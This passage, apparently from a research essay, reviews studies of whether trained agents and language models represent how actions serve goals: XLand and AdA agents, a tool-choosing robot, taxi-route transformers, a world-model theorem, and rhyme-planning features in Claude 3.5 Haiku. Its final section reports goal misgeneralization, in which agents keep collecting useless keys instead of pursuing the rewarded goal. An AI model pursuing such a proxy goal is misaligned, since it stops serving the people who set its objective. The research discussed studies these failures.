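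Someone pointed Kokotajlo to a passage in the paper explaining that the agents fail when they have to build several ramps to climb several floors. This person guessed that the agent sometimes manages to build one ramp and that the task in the table needs more than one. Kokotajlo said he had missed the passage.

This is a reasonable way to reconcile the two, but it leaves a problem. Stooke and colleagues present their table as a list of all the hand-written tasks, and it has only one climbing task. Either that task needs several ramps and the task in the clips is missing from the list, or it needs only one ramp and the table contradicts the clips. Either way, we have no success rate for the task that made the agents famous. The chart doesn't settle this, because its "tool use" bar may refer to the smaller gap.

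The clips are therefore evidence that the agents sometimes got up to the pyramid with the help of objects, but the table suggests that they could not do so reliably across similar tasks. DeepMind acknowledges in its post that the behaviours often look accidental and that intentions are hard to pinpoint, but adds that the behaviours occur consistently.

In the gap tasks they failed, the agents walked into the chasm and could not get out. Training had never included a place with no way out, and Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agents assumed they could not get trapped. The agent also failed a task resembling the old detour experiments. It could find a cube hidden in a complex world, but it obtained no reward when it could see the cube from the start and had no direct path to it. It passed a similar test with a patch of floor as the target, so it did not fail at detours in general.

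### Objects that break when touched

DeepMind's next agent, AdA, could try the same task several times and remember earlier attempts. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained it in a new version of XLand with hidden rules, such as two objects vanishing when they meet and a third appearing. They used a model-based learning algorithm, so AdA's abilities are weaker evidence of what model-free training can produce. On 30 hand-written tasks, AdA improved over repeated attempts about as quickly as human players.

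Some of these tasks are close to substitution tests, because the goal is ordinary but the usual means would ruin it. Nearly all the training tasks required the agent to lift things. In "Spacer tool", the agent has to bring two objects together, but a hidden rule destroys them if the agent lifts or touches them, so it must push them with a third object. In "Transform to transport", the agent must turn one object into something safe to carry, move it, and then turn it back.

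AdA failed both tasks, even after a demonstration. A human expert steered AdA's body to a solution on the first attempt while AdA's memory recorded the camera images, and AdA then continued alone. This makes it less likely that AdA failed only because it had never come across the solution. The same kind of demonstration brought AdA close to the best possible score on some navigation tasks but helped little on several long tasks. Bauer and colleagues think the two failed tasks may be too far from anything in AdA's training. A second agent, which had trained further on the test tasks themselves, also failed both, which suggests that AdA might have been unable to carry out the solution even if it had represented it.

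### A robot that experiments on its tools

Akbulut, Satheesh and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning*, instead built the search for a substitute into the system. Their robot arm can already pull a puck towards itself with a toy hockey stick. When the stick is gone, it has to choose among objects such as a selfie stick, a walking cane and two crowbars.

The system first finds out what made the stick work:

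1. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, looks at the stick and a description of the task and proposes features that might matter. For the stick, these include the length of the shaft and the angle of the blade.
2. The system reconstructs the stick and the scene in a physics simulator. It changes one feature at a time and repeats the pull with each altered stick.
3. It keeps the features that affect success, then tests combinations of them to find the range of values that work. Discarding irrelevant features first is important because the number of combinations grows exponentially.

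To judge a new object, the system views it from one side and adjusts its model of the stick, one relevant feature at a time, until the shapes match as closely as possible. It accepts the object if every resulting value lies within the working range. It then transfers the grip and contact points from the stick to the object, and the real robot carries out the pull. During the lift, it checks the weight and stops if the object is too heavy.

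In the pulling task, length, shaft diameter, blade length, blade angle and mass all mattered, while the thickness and width of the blade made almost no difference. Akbulut and colleagues also tested scooping sweets without the usual spoon, and a four-legged robot that needed something to stand on to reach a shelf. They counted how many of the suitable objects each method placed at the top of its list:

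| Method | Pulling | Scooping | Reaching a shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments on features | 90% | 40% | 66.7% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 choosing from a picture | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| CoTDet, a vision model trained to match objects to tasks | 50% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Simulator test with a full 3D model of each object | 100% | 50% | 100% |

The experiments clearly helped with pulling and scooping, but on the shelf task they did no better than CoTDet. The pulling task included crowbars as decoys, which have roughly the right shape but are too heavy for the arm. Methods that relied on appearance often ranked them highly. The system can still go wrong if the vision-language model never proposes a relevant feature, which happened for about 4% of relevant features. The system also misjudged 2 of 24 objects because the simulator left out physical properties such as the softness of a toy shoe.

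This system has a means-end representation in the sense used here because its designers gave it one. It stores which feature values lead to success and uses them to select a tool. As expected, when Akbulut and colleagues tested the classifier on 1,000 generated tools, it predicted success less accurately when it could use fewer of the relevant features.

The robot's success doesn't show whether training by reward would produce such a record in a system not designed to keep one. Akbulut and colleagues instructed the system to determine which features matter and how to find out, and the vision-language model supplied the candidates. In the XLand agents, any link between slabs and upper floors would have to come from training, and no one has identified where in the network it might be.

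Current robot policies trained by reward can use unfamiliar tools very well, but this doesn't establish whether they represent how a tool serves a goal. *SimToolReal* (2026) trained a policy on many simulated tools, each with a simple handle and head that varied in size and density. A memory of recent interaction lets the policy adjust to properties it cannot see, such as how the weight is distributed. But its goal is a series of positions through which to move a given tool, so it can learn to swing an unfamiliar hammer without representing what the hammer is for. A substitution test would have to take the hammer away and let the policy choose what to pick up instead.

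## A direction-giving transformer forced to detour, and a theorem about agents that cope

A street map is a world model because it records which intersection each turn leads to. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a neural network would build one from lists of turns alone. They used transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and trained them only to predict the next symbol in a sequence. The networks received no map and no reward. To create the training data, the researchers took pickup and drop-off points from records of Manhattan taxi rides and generated routes between them. Each sequence listed the origin, the destination, the turns as compass directions such as "N" or "SW", and an end marker.

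The researchers trained a network on each of three datasets. The first contained 2.9 million shortest paths. The second contained 31 million shortest paths computed after randomly altering street lengths to imitate traffic. The third contained 91 million random walks. On new pairs of origin and destination, all three networks gave valid routes 96% to 99% of the time, and the network trained on the first dataset found the true shortest path in 97% of cases.

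Then came the detours. The researchers did not close any streets. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the turn the network had chosen with a different kind of legal turn, either a random one or the one the network ranked lowest. They made sure that a legal route to the destination always remained, and the network had to carry on from wherever it ended up. With random detours, the share of valid routes was:

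| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with altered street lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

A rough calculation suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make the first network's route invalid. Its training routes averaged about 40 symbols, so at a detour rate of 1%, about two-thirds of rides should contain no detour. When the replacement was the lowest-ranked turn, about the same share of the network's routes, 66%, were valid.

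A likely reason the random-walk network coped better is that random walks include many stretches that lead away from the destination, so the network had learned how to continue from them. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello, where a network trained on artificial games played on almost perfectly after forced moves, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. The random-walk network also had far more training data, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the network trained on altered street lengths was just as large and had ten times as much data as the first, and it coped no better than the first.

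Forcing a detour is not quite a substitution test, because the street the network chose is still open and the taxi can often circle back to it. The network also has to work out its location from the list of turns alone, so it can fail by losing its place even if it has a good map. To imitate a closed street, an experimenter would have to override the same turn at the same intersection every time.

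Vafa and colleagues thought the network's map was at fault. They reconstructed the map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk network, using an algorithm that kept the true intersections and added a false street only when a route required one. The reconstructed map contained streets that pointed in impossible directions, such as one labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. As a control, they randomly relabelled turns in correct routes at the network's own error rate, which produced a much cleaner map. They concluded that the network's world model was incoherent.

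### The map inside the taxi network

Later work has overturned this conclusion for the random-walk network, but not for the other two. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the same networks. They averaged the random-walk network's activations over many visits to each intersection, which gave a characteristic pattern for each one. On new rides, these patterns identified the taxi's position more than 99% of the time.

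To test whether the network uses the patterns, the researchers chose pairs of intersections that are each one turn from the same destination but need different turns to reach it. With the taxi at the first intersection, they subtracted that intersection's pattern from the activations and added the pattern of the second. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then chose the turn that would have been right from the second intersection. It never did so without the edit, and did so in 8% of cases when they added the pattern of a random intersection.

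The network also holds information about where streets lead. The researchers inserted the pattern for one intersection, supplied a turn, and checked which pattern grew most at the next step. For 77% of the 8,934 streets they tested, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew most, out of more than 4,500 candidates. This information links an action to its outcome, which is half of a means-end representation.

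It is less certain that the network uses that link to select the action. Beckmann and colleagues found two main influences on the choice of turn. The pattern for the current intersection favours turns that are legal there, and a separate "goal compass" favours turns in the direction of the destination. When they removed the compass, more than 99% of turns were still legal, but success on the longest trips fell from 94% to 23%. A driver who knows which turns are legal and roughly which way to head can navigate much of Manhattan without considering where each street leads. The network may therefore use its street links mainly to update the taxi's position after each turn. A good test would be to close a street so that the taxi had to drive away from its destination for a while, because the compass alone would steer it wrong.

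The network still fails often in the harshest test, where the lowest-ranked legal turn replaces its choice three-quarters of the time. It makes an illegal turn on about 26% of those rides. Beckmann and colleagues trace this to crowding among the network's patterns for thousands of intersections, which overlap because most of their variation lies in 244 of the 1,600 available dimensions. Repeated detours leave the network far from its destination late in a ride, a situation that training almost never included. The pattern for its true position then weakens, and the pattern for another intersection can favour a turn that does not exist at the true one. When the researchers kept strengthening the correct pattern, the success rate rose from 63% to 72%. At least some of the failures therefore occurred because the network lost track of its position, even though its map was good.

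This may also explain why the reconstructed map looked so much worse than the control. A network that no longer tracks its location correctly makes turns that fit some other part of the city, and random relabelling does not produce that kind of error.

Vafa and colleagues also doubted the map because the random-walk network often failed a test that compares two routes to the same intersection. If the destination is also the same, both routes should allow the same continuations. But in the 146 pairs that Beckmann and colleagues examined, the network's activations showed the correct intersection after both routes, even in the 94 pairs that failed. Moving the destination farther away without changing the two routes cut the score from 98% to 17%, so the test seems to have measured how hard the rest of the ride was.

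In the two networks trained on shortest paths, the averaged patterns reliably identified only 13% and 17% of intersections, although both networks had a working compass. Using a trained probe, Vafa and colleagues had correctly read the current intersection from the same networks more than 90% of the time, so the networks do hold some information about position. But this information did not help them recover, since they completed almost none of the harshest detours. A sense of direction combined with well-practiced responses would explain why they were near-perfect on ordinary routes but failed after one wrong turn.

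The network's design also matters, though less than the training data. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that adding layers improved performance substantially on the taxi task, while widening them hardly helped. In the comparison by Beckmann and colleagues, a narrow network with 48 layers completed 78% of the harshest detours, compared with 63% for the much larger original.

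Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), from the group behind the taxi study, later developed a different test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They briefly retrained networks on small artificial data sets in which the right answer depended only on the true state of the world. A network that has learned those states should then tend to give the same answer for inputs that share a state and different answers for inputs that don't. A network trained on simulated orbits predicted the paths of planets accurately. But when they retrained it to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each slice of the data. Networks trained on Othello tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves.

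The Othello result is compatible with a network having a map of the board, because the random-walk taxi network also stores similar patterns for intersections with the same legal turns, yet can still tell individual intersections apart. The orbit result is harder to explain this way. It is a clear case of a network predicting accurately without the general law it would need to answer a new kind of question.

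### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Among the taxi networks, only the one with a good map coped with detours. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that such a link must hold for one broad class of agents. An agent in this class that does well enough on enough different goals must carry information about what its actions lead to.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can fully observe the state, it can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "eventually reach the doorway, then be inside the room at the next step", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The goal and what has happened so far fully determine which action the agent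 picks.

The main assumption about the agent is competence, in the form of a limit on its regret, or how far it falls short of the best possible performance:

P(the agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent achieves it)

This must hold for every goal up to depth n. If δ is 0.2, for example, the agent has to succeed at least 80% as often as an optimal one. How the agent was built or trained doesn't matter.

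Now let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues show how to calculate an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and an optimal agent, the error is at most 0.1 at depth 51 and at most 0.05 at depth 201. If δ rises to 0.5 at depth 201, the limit is still only about 0.07. An accurate model can therefore be recovered even from an agent that often fails, if it can pursue deep enough goals.

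The method in effect offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose the lever outside the food room now opens the door on only 70% of pulls, and the experimenter does not know this rate. The agent has to pull the lever three times, with the door shut again before each pull. It can choose either the goal that the door opens at most k times or the goal that it opens more than k times. Each goal begins with a different action, so the agent's first move shows which one it has chosen.

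| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | More than 0 |
| 1 | 22% | 78% | More than 1 |
| 2 | 66% | 34% | At most 2 |

An optimal agent switches at k = 2, which gives an estimate of 2/3, but any value of P between 0.50 and 0.79 would produce the same switch. With ten pulls, the agent would switch at k = 7, which narrows the range to about 0.65 to 0.74. Each pull adds two subgoals, one for returning to the lever and pulling it and one for the result, so deeper goals give better estimates. A less competent agent may switch at a different k. If δ is 0.5, it may still bet on more than two openings at k = 2, because that bet's 34% chance of success is just over half the alternative's 66%. The experimenter recovers the whole transition table by repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome.

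The result does not extend to agents that only pursue goals for the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that one cannot derive bounds on any transition probability from the choices of such an agent, even an optimal one. The agent only needs to pick the action most likely to produce the outcome, which it can do without any record of how likely that is.

They also tried a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's assumptions. The average error still fell from 0.17 for the least trained agents at depth 10 to 0.03 for the most trained at depth 600. But these agents chose their actions using an explicit world model they had learned. The experiment therefore shows that the method can find an existing world model, but it does not show that model-free training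 would produce one.

### Information an agent carries and information it uses

An agent can carry information about transitions without using it to choose. A planner could work out the best action for every goal in advance, write the answers in a table and then be switched off. An agent that looks up its answers in this table has only a cached policy, but it satisfies every assumption of the theorem. For the three bets on the lever, the table entries are "more than 0", "more than 1" and "at most 2". An experimenter can infer from these answers how often the lever works, but the agent never does.

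Richens and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They prove that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it. A defender of the stronger conclusion could reply that no real agent could store such a table. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 100 state-action pairs, and so 10²⁰ sequences of ten pairs. A trained network that copes with all these goals must have found a shorter way to store the answers, and a world model is an obvious candidate. This is a good argument, but it depends on limited storage and is not part of the proof, which needs competence on only a small set of goals for each transition.

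The shorter way could be to store only the number at which the agent's choice switches, instead of three separate answers about the lever. That number records how often the lever opens the door and helps select the action, so by the definition used here it would be part of a means-end representation. An agent with three separate entries would make exactly the same choices. Telling the two apart requires examining the agent's internals.

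Richens and colleagues warn that activation interventions risk circular reasoning, because expecting an agent to respond sensibly to an altered representation almost assumes that it has a causal model. This is a fair warning about how to interpret the results, but the method does not determine them in advance. In the taxi network, the right intersection's pattern redirected the taxi far more often than a random one did.

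The theorem is also an imperfect fit for substitution tests, because it varies the goal in a fixed environment, while a substitution test changes the environment and keeps the goal. Richens and colleagues point out that coping with changed environments takes strictly more knowledge. Suppose that pulling a lever lights a lamp and opens a door at the same moment. The lamp's circuit might open the door, or the lever might do both things separately. The transition probabilities are identical in the two cases, so an agent can pursue any goal equally well without knowing which is true. But if someone removes the lamp, the agent needs to know, because the lever might no longer open the door.

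### Two world models behind the same behaviour

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how far an agent's behaviour in a familiar environment reveals what it would do in a changed one. They assume, rather than try to show, that a world model guides the agent's choices. They also assume that the agent picks the action that is best according to its model, and that the model correctly predicts the effects of each action in the familiar environment. Even then, the agent's behaviour there can be consistent with any choice in the changed environment.

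Their example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, for a disease that blood pressure also affects. Two-fifths of patients have good blood pressure. The hospital then wants to use the system on patients who also take a drug that makes everyone's blood pressure good. Bellot and colleagues write down two world models the system might have, which predict these rates of good outcomes:

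| Situation | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

Both models lead the system to choose B for ordinary patients. Once everyone takes the drug, B is still the better choice under the first model, but A is better under the second. The models can differ on this because the drug changes the blood pressure of three-fifths of the patients, and no one has seen how those patients respond to either treatment when their blood pressure is good.

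Bellot and colleagues also work out when an observer can rule out a choice. In this example, the smallest advantage that B could have over A in the system's model, once everyone takes the drug, is:

P(good outcome and good blood pressure | B) − P(good outcome and good blood pressure | A) − P(poor blood pressure)

All three quantities come from ordinary patients, and they give 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. The same calculation for A over B gives 0.2 − 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.8. The observer could rule out the other treatment only if a result were positive, so both remain possible. The results are so low mainly because the last term, the share of patients with poor blood pressure, is large. If that share were only a tenth, a difference of more than 0.1 between the first two terms would be enough to rule out one treatment. Behaviour is therefore a better guide to changes that resemble common situations in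 training, and a poor guide to the unfamiliar changes that make the best substitution tests.

The limits become tighter if the agent has also learned to act well in environments where someone has fixed some of the same variables. Observers who know only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how, can't rule anything out, however long they have watched. A substitution test avoids this problem because the tester makes the change and records what the system chooses. If the system then gave patients treatment B, that would rule out the second model. But many other models agree with the first about this one drug, so the result wouldn't show how the system would respond to the next change.

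## A language model whose planned rhyme is suppressed

An experimenter can also block a means inside the agent by suppressing the internal state that represents it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model that the company released in October 2024. The model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a mark such as a line break. The researchers asked it for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

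The model could have written most of the line without regard to its ending and then picked "rabbit" because it fit and rhymed, or it could have chosen "rabbit" first and written the line to end on it. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers had set out to show that the model does not plan ahead.

### Features and attribution graphs

A single neuron in a language model usually has several unrelated functions, so its activity is hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's neurons using 30 million artificial units called features. Only a few features are active at any moment, and many respond to something recognisable. One is active over the word "green" in many contexts, even when it is misspelled. The researchers label a feature by reading the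 texts that activate it.

They then build a replacement model for a single prompt. It uses features in place of neurons, copies the original model's attention (the mechanism that moves information between tokens), and adds correction terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce. From this they calculate how strongly each active feature affects later features and the output word. They drop the weak links and group similar features by hand to produce an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that led to one word.

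The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers change the features in Claude itself and see what it writes. They suppress a feature by making its value negative, which is a stronger change than setting it to zero.

### Suppressing "rabbit"

In the graph for the couplet, the "it" at the end of the first line activates features for its rhyme sound. At the line break, before the model writes the second line, these rhyme features activate features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The candidate features then feed into features that make the model output "rabbit" at the end of the second line.

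When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features on the line break, the model ended its line with "habit" instead. It also changed the words before the ending, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The graph for the word "like" in the original line suggests that these words changed because the "rabbit" features had also been promoting features for comparisons, which helped to produce "like a starving".

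In another experiment, the researchers suppressed both candidates and inserted the "green" feature, one token at a time. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break. The "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only there, so suppressing them could hardly have worked anywhere else. Inserting "green" also failed at every other token, which is better evidence that the line break is special.

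The researchers also inserted "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. After a first line ending in "light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." One of the successes listed for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the scoring may have been somewhat lenient. The paper gives no comparable success rate for suppressing a word.

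Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan. Across all the prompts they tried, their graphs gave them satisfying insight about a quarter of the time, and they chose to present successes. The poems are good evidence that Claude can plan rhymes, but weak evidence about how often it does.

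### The runner-up was already active

As a substitution test, the experiment involves two levels of means. The goal is a second line that rhymes and makes sense. The final word is a means to that goal, and the words before it are means of reaching it naturally. "Rabbit" is therefore both a means to the rhyme and a subgoal for the rest of the line.

The rhyme and the word that supplies it can be suppressed separately inside the network. Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that when the researchers suppressed the rhyme feature, the line ended in "jaguar", which doesn't rhyme. When they left the rhyme feature alone and suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit", which does. We would expect these results if one part of the network represented the end (the rhyme) and another represented the means (the word), although they come from only one couplet.

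Inserting "green" is a different kind of test, because the experimenters choose the new means and pick one that prevents the rhyme. Anthropic notes that the resulting line was sensible but no longer rhymed. The model used "green" as a target and adapted the rest of the line to it, but showed no sign of checking whether that target still served the rhyme. A strong enough intervention could override such a check, and Lindsey and colleagues don't report how strong theirs was.

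The main weakness of the "habit" result is that "habit" was already active before anyone suppressed "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues regard the presence of several candidates as a sign of planning, but it also fits a simpler explanation. The rhyme sound may activate every word associated with it, with "rabbit" activated more strongly because of the carrot. The model would then choose the strongest candidate, or the next strongest if "rabbit" is suppressed. This explanation has the same structure as the earlier ranked list of habits, with words in place of the lever and the key.

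If the candidates competed only for the last place in the line, the earlier words should have stayed the same. They changed, so this version of the explanation fails for the carrot couplet. A version in which whole phrases compete is harder to exclude. "Like a starving rabbit" and "a powerful habit" are both natural phrases, and a feature for their last word may simply bring the rest along. To count against this, the rewritten words should make the new ending more likely, in many poems and not only where a stock phrase is available:

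P(new ending | rewritten line) > P(new ending | original line)

Another useful test would be to suppress "rabbit" and "habit" together and insert nothing. If a previously inactive rhyming word then became active at the line break, the network would have had to return to the rhyme sound to find another candidate, since a fixed list would have none left.

### Whether the earlier words prepare for the rhyme

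Later studies of open models, whose internals anyone can examine, disagree about how far the earlier words prepare for the ending. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) requires that removing a feature for a future word also change at least one earlier word. This is a weak test, because many disturbances would change an earlier word without the new words preparing for any ending.

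Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use a stricter definition of planning. In forward planning, an internal representation causes a particular word or concept to appear later. In backward planning, it also causes the model to write a context that suits that word. They tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on 985 opening lines. At the end of each line, they suppressed the features for its rhyme sound and amplified those from another couplet. The larger models showed forward planning by producing the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhyming.

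Hanna and Ameisen tested for backward planning by removing the last word from both the original second line and the rewritten one, steering the model towards the new rhyme again and letting it fill the gap. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often after either line, so the rewritten words had not made that rhyme noticeably more likely. They conclude that strong backward planning is absent in couplets, although the results for the larger models lean slightly in its favour.

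The researchers did find planning one word ahead. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to anticipate "accountant" to predict "an" as the next word. Only the 14-billion-parameter model did this consistently, and suppressing its "accountant" features made "an" less likely. This effect was much weaker when the researchers froze all the other features, so much of it passes through intermediate steps rather than a direct association with "an". The model could still have stored "an accountant" as a single unit, but that is less plausible for another task, where it has to choose "is" or "are" before giving the answer to a subtraction.

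Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reach a more positive conclusion from 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Their method needs no transcoder. To steer from "-ing" rhymes to "-ight" rhymes, they average a model's activations at the end of many first lines of each kind and add the difference to a single token:

steering vector = 1.5 × (average for "-ight" lines − average for "-ing" lines)

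After a line about a bird's wing, one model normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward a different rhyme, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In most models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model rhymed without steering.

Maar and colleagues then removed the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the model to complete what was left. In all 23 models, completions of ordinary second lines ended with the original rhyme more often than chance. Completions of steered lines ended with the new rhyme at a similar rate, which suggests that the earlier words in those lines did lead up to it.

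The two tests may disagree because Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in view and kept steering, so the model could take the rhyme from there and needed less help from the second line. Maar and colleagues removed that source, which makes a small amount of preparation easier to detect. But their method uses an average over lines ending in words like "light" and "night", which may carry some of the meaning those words share as well as their sound. The average could then push the second line towards a topic in which "light" is a likely ending, even if the model had not planned the rhyme.

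Both studies also steer the model towards a new rhyme sound, which changes the goal and leaves the model to find a word. Neither experiment directly repeats the suppression of "rabbit", which removes the chosen means but keeps the goal the same.

### Where open models keep the rhyme

Claude's representation of candidate rhyme words at the line break is the most distinctive part of the result. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for something similar in three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. Probes could identify the coming rhyme word from activations at the line break, most clearly in the larger models. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) likewise found information about later steps in networks trained to find paths. The activations these networks computed from the prompt contained more information about the second intermediate point on a path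 than about the first. The models in both studies may not use this information.

Ma and Rui therefore replaced the activations at one token with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. When they did this in every layer at once, the second line took the other couplet's rhyme at these rates:

| Model | Replacing the last word of line one | Replacing the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
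| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. About halfway through its layers, five attention heads (the components that copy information between tokens) carry the rhyme from the line's last word to the line break. Changing only what these heads copied redirected 57% of the lines. The percentages come from only five pairs of prompts, but Maar and colleagues also found a pronounced effect at the line break in this model and in Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test.

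The other models mostly get the rhyme sound directly from the last word of the first line. That word determines the sound the next line must end with, but not which word will supply it. In the terms used for the carrot couplet, these models have the end (the rhyme sound) available throughout the second line, but the experiments don't show that they have already chosen a means (a particular word).

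In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to recreate Anthropic's intervention in models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. At the line break, he suppressed features for the expected rhyme and inserted a feature for another word. In one version of the test, on Gemma 2 2B, the inserted word "around" became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 cases, as in "Around the town, she went about." The end of the line still rhymed as before. In the published examples from Claude, the inserted word came at the end of the line, which is better evidence of a plan than a general increase in the word's likelihood.

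Jacopin used transcoder features that directly promote a word, so he might have missed a plan stored in some other form. He therefore replaced the entire state at the line break in Gemma 2 2B with the state from a poem identical except for its rhyme word. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, which is not a significant difference. This rules out a sizeable effect at the line break, but the model could still use the original rhyme word just before the break, as most of Ma and Rui's models do.

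Jacopin presents his result as a limit on where Anthropic's finding holds, since Claude 3.5 Haiku is far larger than the models he tested. Researchers outside Anthropic cannot repeat the original experiment to check, because neither the model nor its transcoder is public.

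## Agents examined inside: keys, doors and chains of tool calls

An experimenter can also make a means pointless without blocking it, for example by putting a key in a maze without locks. An agent that fetches keys in order to open locks should walk past the key, while one that has only learned to fetch keys will pick it up. As with the upturned trap tube, the result means little unless the useless action leaves the agent worse off.

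### Agents that collect too many keys

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in mazes that contained keys and chests. An agent picks up a key by walking over it and opens a chest by walking up to it, which uses up one key. Only opening chests earns reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. The surplus keys earned no reward, and the delay reduced the discounted reward from the chests.

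This is an example of what Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what training rewarded. They acknowledge that more than one goal could explain the behaviour in their experiments. The agents still opened chests, so a fixed habit of fetching keys first and then opening chests would also explain it.

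Some arithmetic shows why training did not correct them. Let K be the number of keys the agent holds or can still collect, and C the number of closed chests. The number of chests it can still open is:

chests still to come = min(K, C)

Each opening removes one key and one chest, so the difference between C and K never changes within a maze. If a training maze starts with 3 keys and 6 chests, there are always 3 more chests than keys, and the minimum is always K. Every key in training can therefore open a chest, and a network that counts keys and ignores how many chests are left makes no mistakes there. In a test maze with 6 keys and 3 chests, the minimum is C, and three of the keys have no chest to open.

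Under the Q-learning rule from the food room, the first action to gain value is walking up to a chest with a key in hand, because a reward follows immediately. The actions that lead to it gain value next, and eventually so does picking up the key. If the reward is 1, the discount is 0.9 and the chest opens five steps after the agent takes the key, taking the key ends up with a value of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The agent can then fetch keys because doing so has a high value, whether or not there is a chest to open. Langosco and colleagues used a different algorithm, but it also relies on learned estimates of future reward.

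A key that has gained value in this way is not quite an end in itself. If training continued in mazes with surplus keys, the value of taking one would fall because no reward would follow, whereas a key that earned reward directly would keep its value. But once training has stopped, the agent can behave identically in both cases, so an observer can't tell from what it collects whether a key is an end or a means with a cached value.

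### When rare counterexamples are not enough

Adding a few mazes with surplus keys to the training set may not help. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a general result about this. Suppose that an agent's total reward in any maze lies between 0 and 1, and that a fraction α of the training mazes penalise the wrong goal. An agent with the wrong goal loses nothing in the other mazes and at most 1 in these, so:

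average loss in training ≤ α

Real training stops short of the optimum. If it can stop anywhere within ε of the best possible average, and α is no larger than ε, it can stop at the agent with the wrong goal. That agent may face many more such mazes after training. If they make up a fraction β of the later mazes and the agent loses more than C in each, where C is now an amount of reward, its average loss is more than βC. For example, suppose surplus keys appear in 1% of training mazes and in every later maze, and the agent loses 0.3 each time. Its average loss is then 0.003 in training and 0.3 afterwards.

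The theorem shows only that training can end this way. In a related experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the coin always lay at the end of the level during training, and agents learned to run to the end instead of to the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training mazes in which the agent's regret is high. An agent that hoards keys has high regret where keys are plentiful, so it keeps being trained on such mazes until it stops hoarding. They prove that an idealised version of this method prevents goal misgeneralization. In their experiments, existing versions did better than random sampling but sometimes failed to prevent it. The method also needs a reward that is correct in the unusual mazes.

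Such training may improve the agent, but it also makes surplus keys familiar, so a tester can no longer use them to find out whether the agent represents what keys are for. The tester would need another way to make keys useless.

### Several keys in a fixed order

In the maze game Heist, which Langosco and colleagues adapted for their experiment, up to three locks block the way to a gem, and the player must collect the blue, green and red keys in that order. Researchers later trained a small network on this game, then placed it in a maze with no locks and with the gem and the three keys in separate arms. The network could have gone straight to the gem, but it went for the blue key first in about 93% of trials.

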